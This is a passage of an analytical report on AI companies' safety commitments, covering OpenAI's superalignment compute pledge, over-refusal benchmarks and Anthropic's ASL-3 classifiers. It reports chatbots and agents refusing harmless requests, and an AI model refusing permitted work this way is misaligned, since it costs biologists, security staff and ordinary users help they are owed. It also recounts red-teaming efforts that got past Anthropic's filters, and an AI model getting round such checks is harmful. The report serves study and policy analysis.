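OpenAI's compute pledge of July 2023 specified an amount from the start. *Introducing Superalignment* (OpenAI, 2023) announced a new team to work on superalignment, the problem of making AI systems much smarter than humans do what humans intend. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the team. OpenAI warned that such systems could lead to human extinction and said it had no way to control them. It aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years.

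OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means computing power, mostly from the specialised chips that train and run AI models. It was central to the plan, which was to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one and then use vast amounts of compute to multiply its work. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes Leike as saying that 20 per cent was "not a small amount".

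But the promise was less precise than it looked. The 20 per cent applied to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would shrink as a share of the total whenever the company bought more chips. Spread evenly over the four years, it came to 5 per cent of the 2023 amount per year. The announcement also left unclear who would get the compute. OpenAI first promised it to "this effort", just after introducing the team, but later promised it to the problem of superintelligence alignment and said that many teams would contribute.

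Ten months later the team no longer existed. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Fortune that it had never received anything close to the promised amount (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter and let researchers ask for more in between, but its leaders routinely refused the team's requests. One source said that nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent, and that OpenAI could have meant to provide 1 or 2 per cent in each of the first three years and most of the rest in the fourth.

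On that reading, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise in May 2024, because it had until 2027 to deliver. The refused requests are better evidence of weak commitment than the shortfall. If OpenAI had intended to provide most of the compute later, it could still have granted some of those requests, and it would have needed to keep a team or some other effort to use the later compute.

The sources disagreed about when the compute shortage started. Five said access got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, who soon returned. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the one leader with enough influence to argue for its compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning. All spoke anonymously, several because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, but Leike supported the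 central claim under his own name.

Sutskever's departure became public in mid-May 2024, and Leike announced his resignation the same week. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute, and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other parts of the company.

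OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the 20 per cent. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, thanked Leike publicly and wrote that OpenAI needed to keep improving its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. The approach they described put more weight on rigorously testing models then in development than on theories about controlling future ones. This is defensible, because researchers can run experiments on a model that exists. But OpenAI had set up the superalignment team because it expected existing methods to fail on much more capable systems, and the new approach did not replace that work.

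### Who lost credit

The four questions from the start of this report have different answers for the promise of compute and for the team. The part of the promise that OpenAI didn't keep saved it resources, so on its own it is a token commitment or a case of policy-practice decoupling. OpenAI did put salaries, some compute and ten months of skilled researchers' work into the team, which produced some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. But the team didn't reach its goal, and one of Kahn's sources said that the lack of compute had blocked its more ambitious ideas. This makes the team a half-committed measure, although a fully funded team might also have failed, and OpenAI had admitted from the outset that success was not guaranteed.

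Most of the promises to governments are harder to classify, because nobody has measured what companies spent on them or what they would have done without them. The White House commitments look mostly token, apart from expensive items such as outside red-teaming. xAI's threshold and the weakened pause promises would have seriously burdened the companies only if they had kept them when it mattered. It is too early to classify the 2026 accord.

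The evidence of lost credibility is strongest for OpenAI itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in the same period, told Vox that he had gradually lost trust in the company's leadership to handle highly capable AI responsibly. Kahn wrote that the episode raised doubts about OpenAI's other public commitments. These are the views of a former employee and a journalist, not a measurement of public opinion, but both blame OpenAI. The company still came first among the 16 in Wang and colleagues' scores. It earned the point for advancing safety research but missed the one for empowering its trust and safety teams.

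Some observers have lost faith in voluntary commitments in general. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) presented the Future of Life Institute's findings as a failure of self-policing, and Gallagher concludes that companies that write their own rules will converge on the weakest ones. This looks like an early form of the damage that Bhopal did to chemical companies' shared reputation. But these critics want independent checks and stronger standards, and their distrust of companies' promises has, if anything, made them keener on safety work.

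Governments have been more forgiving. At Seoul, they accepted signatures from companies including OpenAI in the month its superalignment team collapsed, and the White House turned to voluntary promises again in 2026. Officials don't necessarily trust such promises. The Trump administration has repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal legislation, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), so a voluntary accord may have been the most it would accept.

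Some lawmakers built on the voluntary frameworks. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and the European Union's code of practice places similar duties on companies that sign it. The voluntary frameworks therefore led to stronger measures, but the laws have the same main weakness, since companies still write the rules and judge their own compliance. Gallagher doubts that the penalties will change much, since SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation and investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion.

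## Chatbots that refuse harmless requests

Training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests places much of the burden on users, because the chatbot also refuses some harmless requests, a problem researchers call over-refusal. In a well-known example from 2023, users complained that Anthropic's Claude 2.1 had refused to kill a process in the programming language Python. To "kill" a process means to stop a running program.

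### Why models refuse harmless requests

Developers usually teach a model to refuse by training it on dangerous requests paired with refusals. If "kill" appears mostly in requests about violence, the model may learn to refuse whenever it meets the word. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) call this lexical overfitting and consider it the likely cause of the needless refusals they found. They couldn't confirm it because the companies had not published their training data. A separate filter that scans requests and answers, as in Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, can similarly block harmless requests, which are called false positives.

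Uneven penalties make the problem worse. If training penalises a harmful answer 20 times as heavily as a needless refusal, the model scores best by refusing any request with more than about a 5 per cent chance of being harmful, even though most requests near that threshold are innocent. Such a ratio may be sensible for questions about pandemic viruses, but not for questions about video games. Companies face a similar imbalance, because a harmful answer can lead to a news story or a lawsuit, while a user who gets a needless refusal usually just gives up.

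### Early measurements

XSTest contains 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as "What's the best way to gut a fish?" It also has 200 harmful questions with similar wording, so that a model can't do well by answering everything. Röttger and colleagues labelled every answer by hand. The table shows how often each model refused outright.

| Model | Harmless questions refused | Harmful questions refused |
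|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, with Meta's original system prompt | 38% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2, without it | 14% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| Mistral 7B, with a safety prompt | 9.6% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 97.5% |

A system prompt is a standing set of instructions that a developer adds to every conversation. With Meta's original system prompt, Llama 2 partly refused 22 per cent of the harmless questions, on top of those it refused fully. Meta removed the prompt after criticism from Röttger and colleagues, among others. Llama 2 then refused far fewer harmless questions and still didn't fully answer any of the harmful ones. On this test, at least, much of its over-refusal had not made it safer.

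Mistral's safety prompt is a better example of a half-committed measure. Mistral had deliberately released its model without moderation, then added a prompt with instructions to behave safely. With the prompt, the model refused harmless questions but still fully answered seven harmful ones, including requests for help with theft and fraud. GPT-4 did better on both counts. GPT-4 was also more capable, so more thorough safety training may not explain the whole difference, but the comparison suggests that Mistral's users had harmless questions refused because the safeguard was crude.

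Röttger and colleagues consider needless refusals less serious than unsafe answers. A needless refusal makes a model less helpful but does not obviously hurt anyone, so they think some over-refusal is acceptable if it makes the model much safer.

Newer models soon answered nearly all of XSTest's harmless questions, so Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built a larger and harder test, *OR-Bench*. They had a lightly restricted model write harmful requests and turn each one into five harmless ones. Three other models then voted on whether the results were harmless. This produced 80,000 prompts. The researchers selected about 1,000 that at least three leading models had refused, and kept 600 harmful prompts for comparison.

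Across 32 models, those that refused the most harmful prompts also tended to refuse the most harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean identical rankings). The trade-off also appears between versions of the same model. An early version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 57 per cent of the hard harmless prompts. A later version refused only 13 per cent of them, but it also refused only 62 per cent of the harmful prompts. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was much safer than Gemini 1.0 Pro, but it refused 88 per cent of the hard harmless prompts, up from 10 per cent.

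These rates are far higher than ordinary users would see, because Cui and colleagues built the hard set from prompts that had already caused refusals. The correlation also reflects how companies had built their models by 2024, and does not prove that safety requires over-refusal. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus refused 91 per cent of the hard harmless prompts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 44 per cent, and Anthropic's models still rejected most harmful prompts.

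### OpenAI's safe completions

A model that can only answer or refuse has to guess what the user intends, and users can disguise their intentions. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 model two requests for the same electrical details about setting off a firework material from a distance. The model answered the request that read like an engineering problem and refused the blunter one. Refusal training had made the model sensitive to tone without preventing it from giving out information that OpenAI considered dangerous.

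OpenAI's alternative, which it used for GPT-5, is to judge the answer instead of the request. During training, each answer gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is *h* × *s*. A dangerous answer has a safety score of 0, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but gets a low reward because it is unhelpful. If a full answer would be dangerous, the model can still get a good reward by giving general information or suggesting a safe alternative. OpenAI calls such an answer a safe completion.

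Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two models that differed only in their safety training, and by comparing GPT-5 with o3. They used about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations. In the first comparison, the safe-completion model was safer on dual-use requests, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about as safe on harmless and malicious ones. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones. Its mistakes were also less serious. Of its unsafe answers to biology questions, 14.7 per cent carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's.

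Innocent users gained less than the headline results suggest. In the matched comparison, helpfulness rose by more than a point on a four-point scale for malicious requests, but only slightly for harmless and dual-use ones. The scale gives a bare refusal the lowest mark, so a model can improve its score on malicious requests by declining more constructively. Some professionals may get less help than before. For example, GPT-5 withheld the firework details that o3 had supplied and suggested that anyone planning a licensed display consult the manufacturer.

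Human reviewers also rated the safe-completion model in the matched pair more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons, against 30 per cent for the other model, and found the two about equally safe. OpenAI ran these tests on its own method, but later outside research has continued in the same direction. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, keeps the refusals but aims to make them more informative.

### Whether newer models have eased the trade-off

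Over-refusal of everyday requests now looks rare. Anthropic's published test results in the *Claude 4.1 System Card* show that Claude Opus 4.1 refused 0.08 per cent of harmless requests. The rate rose to 0.23 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, mostly because of prompts about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking, according to the review *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety*. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

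Chatbots refuse biologists' harmless questions much more often. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on 542 questions written by specialists. The models were supposed to refuse 398 dangerous questions and answer the other 144. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the strictest, refusing 96.4 per cent of the dangerous questions but answering only 76.3 per cent of the acceptable ones. Most models answered more than 98 per cent of the acceptable questions, though many did so partly because they refused so little. At the permissive extreme, DeepSeek-V3.1 refused only 5.6 per cent of the dangerous questions.

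Claude's needless refusals were mainly on topics close to dangerous ones, such as general questions about biosafety. This helps explain how one company can report refusal rates below 1 per cent while the rate in a biology test is more than 20 per cent. A typical user rarely asks such questions, but a virologist may ask them every day, so people in a few professions can be refused often even when the average rate is low.

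Marshall and colleagues' results also provide some independent support for safe completions. GPT-5 and o3 refused almost the same share of the dangerous questions, about 73 per cent, but GPT-5 answered slightly more of the acceptable ones, roughly 98 per cent or more. The two models differ in other ways, so the training method may not fully explain the result.

Google's results are stronger evidence that a company can make a chatbot refuse more dangerous questions without making it much less willing to answer acceptable ones. Between two tests in 2026, the share of dangerous questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused rose from 45.5 to 73.5 per cent, while its answers to acceptable questions changed by no more than about 2 percentage points. But Gemini was still much less strict than Claude, and closing that gap may be harder. Progress can also reverse, as it did for GPT-5.5, which refused 67 per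 cent of the dangerous questions in the first test and 52 per cent in the second.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of a biological topic more precisely. Each of its 47 sets contains three requests for the same protein-design task with different targets: a human protein, a protein from a dangerous microbe, and either a toxin or a protein from a more tightly regulated microbe. Refusal rates among 19 models ranged from less than 1 per cent to about 95 per cent. On the benchmark's leaderboard, from Applied Scientific Intelligence, Claude Opus 4.6 refused a third of the requests about human proteins and all of those in the riskiest group, while Grok 4.20 refused 3 per cent and 82 per cent respectively.

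Claude Opus 4.7 distinguished risky requests from harmless ones less well than earlier Opus models did. The gap between its refusal rates for the riskiest and the harmless requests was 65 per cent smaller, and it refused no more of the risky ones. Nearly all Claude refusals gave the same reason, which Weidener and colleagues take as a sign that the refusals came from standard templates rather than case-by-case reasoning.

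Neither biology test shows which model is best. Even the riskiest requests in RefusalBench's main set describe legitimate research, so refusing all of them is not clearly right. The tests also gave conflicting results for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model. It refused about 95 per cent of RefusalBench's requests, most of which were not in the riskiest group, but less than 30 per cent of BioTIER's dangerous questions. How researchers access a model and score its answers evidently affects the results a great deal.

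AI agents also over-refuse. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) tests how well agents decide whether to take an action or hold back. They held back in 28.1 per cent of the cases where they should have acted, and acted in 1.0 per cent of those where they should have held back. About half of the scenarios are meant to provoke needless caution, so it is probably less common in everyday use.

How much users benefit from strict refusals depends on how easily someone with bad intentions can use another chatbot. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of BioTIER's 398 dangerous questions, so leakage, the share of risky activity that moves to a competitor, could be high. But Marshall and colleagues did not check whether the answers were accurate, and the most permissive models are generally less capable. A strict policy at one leading company might still keep attackers from getting the best help.

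### The charge of safety theatre

Some people in the AI safety field worry more about the field's reputation than about inconvenience to users. In 2022 a contributor to an online forum for effective altruism, a philanthropic movement active in AI safety, described public filters on AI models as safety theatre, because companies seemed to be protecting themselves from liability while claiming to protect users. The contributor argued that a model was not safe if it could still produce harmful material behind the filter, and that hiding this material might delay the discovery of serious faults. The contributor added that if companies called such filtering "AI safety", people who disliked the filters would dismiss work on catastrophic risks too.

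The essay compares these filters with showy hygiene measures during the COVID-19 pandemic, which its author blames for a loss of trust in public health institutions. It recommends changing what a model learns, where possible, instead of blocking users' requests, admitting when a rule exists to avoid lawsuits, and using different words for different kinds of safety work. Its evidence that people were already dismissing the field is a handful of Twitter posts. The author acknowledges that some of the recommendations rest on intuition.

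One reader agreed and thought the danger was greatest among conservatives, libertarians and centrists who already saw technology companies as politically biased. The author answered that people on the left were just as frustrated when filters blocked sex education or discussion of gay and transgender issues. Another reader found the argument about reputation unconvincing. This reader said that the quarrel between researchers who study bias and those who study catastrophic risk was much older than these filters, and that a few posts did not show that the public confused the two groups. The same reader also thought someone had to stop models from producing threats and abuse.

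Participants in a later forum discussion debated who was responsible. One said that the people who write detailed content rules at AI companies are mostly not those who work on catastrophic risk, although researchers worried about catastrophe had helped develop the training method that companies use to enforce the rules. Others accused safety advocates of blurring the distinction themselves to gain political allies or influence within their companies. According to a secondhand report, staff at some companies had become mildly disillusioned with safety work after seeing managers panic over trivial failures in minor models.

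The division of labour helps decide who is at fault, but it does little to protect a shared reputation. A user who is refused "for safety reasons" can't see which team wrote the rule, just as the public could not tell one chemical company from another after Bhopal. The two kinds of work also overlap technically, so if a company can't make its chatbot follow a rule about insults, users have some reason to doubt that the chatbot will follow one about weapons.

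### Gemini's images and the order on "woke AI"

In February 2024, Google suspended Gemini's ability to create images of people, three weeks after launching it. Users who asked for German soldiers from the Nazi era had received pictures that included Black and Asian people in uniform. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior Google executive, explained in a blog post that Google had tuned the model to show a range of people without allowing for requests where that made no sense. He said the model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. Only the second fault was over-refusal, and neither involved safeguards against catastrophe.

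On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. One of its examples of bias is a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in images. The description fits Gemini, though the order does not name Google.

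The order criticizes diversity, equity and inclusion policies and applies only to what the government buys. It does not oppose refusals to help with weapons or hacking, and the administration's AI Action Plan, published the same day, called for the government to test frontier models for national security risks. The order therefore does not prove that clumsy filters turned the government against AI safety.

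Better evidence of a link comes from the previous month, when the administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the announcement, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained about censorship and regulation under the guise of national security. He was treating content rules and security rules as parts of the same problem, much as the 2022 essay had warned. But the administration also wanted less regulation for economic reasons. The renamed body continued to test models for dangerous capabilities, so the word "safety" seems to have lost more credibility than the testing did.

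### Blocked professionals and verified access

By 2026 the most substantial complaints came from people whose work resembles an attack, such as security staff who examine malicious code and look for weaknesses to fix. In 2,390 real examples from an American student cyber-defence competition, models refused defensive requests containing words associated with attacks 2.72 times as often as equivalent requests in neutral language. Years after the complaint about killing a Python process, models were still refusing requests because of their wording.

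Talos, the threat research arm of the technology company Cisco, argues in *The safety penalty* that security teams shouldn't rely on models that may refuse legitimate work. It advises organisations to track refusals and plan around them. Biologists have a similar problem when they use a model to run several research tools in sequence, because one refusal can stop the whole process. Weidener and colleagues report that one company's model gave useful answers on tasks they consider routine in their field, while another's refused outright.

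Anthropic's experience in June 2026 shows that a low average rate of over-refusal doesn't rule out problems in particular areas. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* reports very low over-refusal in the areas its usage policy covers, but discusses its cybersecurity safeguards separately. AIToolly (2026), a site that aggregates AI news, soon relayed complaints that the model had flagged even an ordinary blog post as a cybersecurity or biology concern. The complaints were anecdotal, but Anthropic acknowledged a similar trade-off in another model that month. On cybersecurity tests in its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones.

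Companies have responded with verified access, which means checking who a person is and what they do, then relaxing some restrictions for them. OpenAI does this through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Verification addresses the main weakness of refusals, which is that a defender and an attacker can send the same request. Marshall and colleagues propose something similar for biology. Models would answer harmless questions for everyone, discuss riskier research methods with verified scientists, and answer the most dangerous questions only for specially vetted biosecurity experts.

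Vetting shifts some of the burden but doesn't remove it. According to OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers*, the combination of vetted programmes and strict safeguards is hindering legitimate defenders and researchers. Independent researchers and students may also find it harder to prove their credentials than employees of a large firm. Nobody should have to prove their identity to ask the harmless biology questions that Claude refused, so for those users the model or its filters still have to become more accurate.

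Political pressure in 2026 may make companies more cautious. In June the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, partly because of a report that users could get around their safeguards. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, said she had seen the findings, which came from Amazon, and that they involved prompts for defensive work. Security experts quoted in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) feared that companies would remove abilities that defenders already use. Less than a year earlier, the order on "woke AI" had attacked models for bias, but this time the government was punishing a developer because its safeguards looked too weak. If it keeps doing so, companies will have even more reason to prefer a needless refusal to a harmful answer.

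The professionals who complain mostly ask for better safeguards or an exemption from them. Weidener and colleagues, for example, included 15 requests that they think every responsible model should refuse, and criticised models that answered them. Such complaints are evidence of lost trust in particular products, but much weaker evidence that over-refusal has turned these professionals against protection from catastrophic misuse.

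## Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with safeguards it had not used on any earlier model. Anthropic's RSP had described them under the name ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). They include filters and monitoring to stop people from using the model to build weapons, and security controls to stop thieves from copying its weights and running it without the filters.

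The safeguards took a lot of money and staff time, but their goal was narrow and Anthropic largely implemented them. They may therefore be a counterexample, an expensive safety measure that mostly achieved its goal.

### Acting before the risk was clear

The RSP required ASL-3 for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic did not know whether Opus 4 could give that much help. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the model did clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some of the relevant tests, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before.

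Under the RSP, a model needed the stronger safeguards unless Anthropic could show that the model was far enough below the threshold. Anthropic could do that for Sonnet 3.7 but not for Opus 4. It also said that acting early would let it test and refine the safeguards before it needed them, and that it might remove them if further tests showed that Opus 4 was less dangerous than it feared.

Further tests didn't settle the question. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests doesn't show that a beginner could make a weapon with the model's help. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

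A company that waited for proof of high risk would therefore have released several more models without the safeguards. Because of the same uncertainty, no one can say how much danger the safeguards have removed.

### How the filters work

Anthropic calls its filters Constitutional Classifiers. They are language models trained to sort conversations into harmful and harmless ones. The "constitution" is a list, in ordinary language, of what users may and may not ask for. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that may explain high-school chemistry but may not help anyone acquire restricted chemicals. Another language model uses the list to write many conversations of both kinds, and the classifiers learn from these. If a new threat appears, researchers can edit the list and retrain the classifiers without changing the main model.

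In the original design, one classifier reads the user's request. A second reads the answer as the model writes it and repeatedly estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. A lower threshold catches more harmful answers but also cuts off more harmless ones.

Anthropic kept the filters' goal narrow. They at first covered only biological weapons, although the RSP's threshold covered four kinds of weapon, and they were not meant to hide single facts that anyone can look up. Anthropic expected that an amateur would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months to build a weapon, so it worried most about universal jailbreaks, techniques that reliably get past a model's safeguards on most questions in a field. It offered rewards of up to $26,000 to people who reported one, and ran slower, more accurate checks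 on past conversations to find jailbreaks that the filters had missed.

The RSP called more broadly for safeguards that made Anthropic "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) interpreted this as putting "significant obstacles" in the way of the most likely paths to harm, and acknowledged that stricter interpretations were possible. When Anthropic made the commitment, almost anyone could easily use universal jailbreaks, so even the lenient interpretation required a large improvement. But Anthropic wrote the standard, chose how to interpret it and then judged that it had passed.

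### What the filters cost

Sharma and colleagues had published the first results in January 2025. They invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part, spending more than 3,000 hours in total by the researchers' estimate. Nobody got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions in even half the detail that an unprotected model gave. But the prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, far too much for a commercial product.

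The researchers then built a more practical version with smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted topics. They tested it on automated attempts to extract information about chemical weapons, and the classifiers cut the success rate from 86 per cent to less than 5 per cent. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They also increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent.

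These results came from two different systems. People had spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype, but the evidence for the practical version came from automated tests. Anthropic later ran a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the filters on the first question, four got past them on all eight, taking about 50 hours on average. That challenge also used an earlier version of the filters. Anthropic warned that the filters it put into use might be weaker, because they were smaller and set to block fewer harmless requests.

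*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the design Anthropic had a year later, which needs much less compute. A language model produces many internal numbers as it writes. The new system runs a simple calculation on them, called a probe, to check every conversation with almost no extra compute. It sends the most suspicious conversations, about 5.5 per cent, to a larger classifier that reads the question and answer together. Since the probe only refers conversations for a second check, it can be oversensitive without blocking many users.

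The table compares the new system with the older filters and two intermediate designs. A serious weakness here means an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

| System | Computing cost (older filters = 100) | Real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older filters | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier reading question and answer together | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
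| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the single classifier. If the older filters in this comparison increased the compute needed to run a model by roughly the 23.7 per cent that Sharma and colleagues reported, the final system would increase it by less than 1 per cent.

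The new design accounts for only a small part of the fall in needless refusals. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05 per cent with the first paper's 0.38 per cent, but their own version of the older filters already refused only 0.073 per cent. The improvement in security is also uncertain. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the older filters' rate they would have found three or four, so luck could explain part of the difference. The reduction in computation is so large that neither doubt affects it.

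### Why most blocked requests are harmless

Suppose people send a model 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. A filter catches 95 of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.38 per cent of the harmless ones. It blocks about 38,000 harmless requests, or 400 for each harmful one it catches, because harmless requests are so much more common.

The next table uses the same invented traffic and varies only the false-positive rate. The first three rates are the refusal rates from the two papers. These refusal rates are close to false-positive rates because nearly all real traffic is harmless.

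| False-positive rate | Harmless requests blocked per day | Blocked for each harmful one caught |
|---|---|---|
| 44% (the prototype) | 4.4 million | about 46,000 |
| 0.38% (first practical version) | 38,000 | 400 |
| 0.05% (successor) | 5,000 | 53 |
| 0.01% (hypothetical) | 1,000 | 11 |

Catching more of the harmful requests would barely change these ratios. At a false-positive rate of 0.38 per cent, a filter that caught all 100 would still block 380 harmless requests for each harmful one. The ratios depend much more on how rare harmful requests are. If there were only 10 a day, the filter would block ten times as many harmless requests for each harmful one it caught.

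Whether 400 needless refusals are too many depends on what the harmful request would have led to. If each needless refusal wastes a dollar's worth of someone's time, the first practical version costs users $400 for every harmful request it catches, and its successor costs them $53. That price is very low if even a small fraction of the harmful requests come from people who could build a weapon, but too high if almost all come from curious people who would never try.

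As with over-refusal in general, scientists are likely to bear more of this burden than most users. Sharma and colleagues found that the added refusals were more noticeable on chemistry questions. Anthropic exempts some vetted customers, but only organisations it has an established relationship with.

### Protecting the weights

Anthropic introduced more than 100 controls for the security half of ASL-3. An employee who needs access to model weights, for example, must give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires. Most of the controls follow established practice at other security-conscious companies.

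The most unusual safeguard limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A large model's weights take up a lot of space, so a thief would have to move them slowly or risk setting off an alarm. In May 2025 these limits were still preliminary. Anthropic reported that 5.2 per cent of its employees worked in security or related jobs, near the bottom of the standard's expected range of 5 to 10 per cent.

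The best inside account of the results comes from Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) considers the security effort a mixture of success and failure. He thinks it increased Anthropic's capacity for security work, but he worries that the focus on protecting model weights led the company to neglect many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks.

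Staff also disagreed about what they were trying to achieve. Some believed that even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower target, which he thinks Anthropic probably met even without the limits on outgoing data. He still regards the limits as a reasonable bet. The version of the standard published with Anthropic's May 2025 report did not require protection against employees with access to the weights, so some staff were pursuing a goal the company had not officially set.

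### Eleven months without filters for contractors

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that the filters had never run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people had unfiltered access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A software setting intended for internal use had turned off the filters and kept the conversations out of Anthropic's review systems.

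This is policy-practice decoupling on a large scale, even if nobody intended it. The ASL-3 standard allowed weaker safeguards for trusted users only if other controls, such as vetting and record-keeping, gave equivalent protection. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic admitted that someone planning to misuse a model could probably have got a job with one of those vendors.

Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had typed, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the 62 that didn't and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations had both legitimate and dangerous uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased the real-world risk. That is plausible, but it depends on Sonnet 5 having flagged the right transcripts.

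The gap did not affect the filters on Claude's public service, so it is still fair to say that Anthropic largely carried out the measure. But it weakens the company's assessment of itself. When Anthropic announced in February 2026 that ASL-3 had proved feasible, the contractors' filters had been off for nine months, and the company had not considered those platforms a source of risk. It has since raised its estimate of the risk its models posed at that time from very low to low, and said the discovery made other gaps more likely. The Next Web reports a second lapse on the same platforms, in which a few contractors obtained an access key that let them use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without biological filters for about two weeks.

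### Whether the filters were worth the effort

Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models this resistant to misuse without something like the RSP. Building the classifiers was only part of the work. Engineers had to fit them into the systems that run Claude, other staff had to handle complaints and requests for exemptions, and partner companies that sell access to Claude had to run the same filters. Many of these people had other priorities. A publicly declared goal, with a senior officer responsible for it, made it harder for any of them to put the work off.

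He is much less sure that the result justified the effort, calling himself "pretty uncertain" and conceding that the researchers might have done something more useful with their time. Strong protection on a few topics may also be worth less than moderate protection on many.

Karnofsky works for Anthropic, helped write its 2025 report on the safeguards and later led the rewrite of the RSP, so he has reasons to credit the old policy with some success and to criticise the parts he replaced. His doubts about the filters are more persuasive than his praise because they don't benefit his employer.

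Outside assessments are harder to find. Government AI institutes in Britain and the United States and the research group FAR.AI tested versions of the newer filters, but the figures in Cunningham and colleagues' comparison come from Anthropic's own testing programme. In the discussion below Karnofsky's essay, one critic, who said they had thought about the question for only about five hours, guessed that someone could get past the safeguards on basically any model with about ten hours of work. That is very little time for anyone prepared to spend months on a biological weapon.

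Others replied that the critic's example involved a chemical weapon, which Anthropic's safeguards did not cover at the time. A member of the team that published the example said the team later got past the biological filters too, after roughly 40 hours of work, and reported the weakness, which has since been fixed. Another argument in Anthropic's favour is that someone who must make many attempts is easier to detect. Forty hours of skilled work would probably discourage a casual user but not a determined group. That matches the "significant obstacles" Anthropic promised but is well short of reliable protection.

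There is little sign that the filters discredited safety work. Anthropic says some other companies have since adopted similar filters for biological weapons, which suggests that competitors thought them worth copying. This also reduces any competitive disadvantage Anthropic faces from running its own. Anthropic called the cost reasonable without giving a total, so outsiders can check the computing figures but not how much staff time the project took from other work.

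### Ambitious but achievable goals

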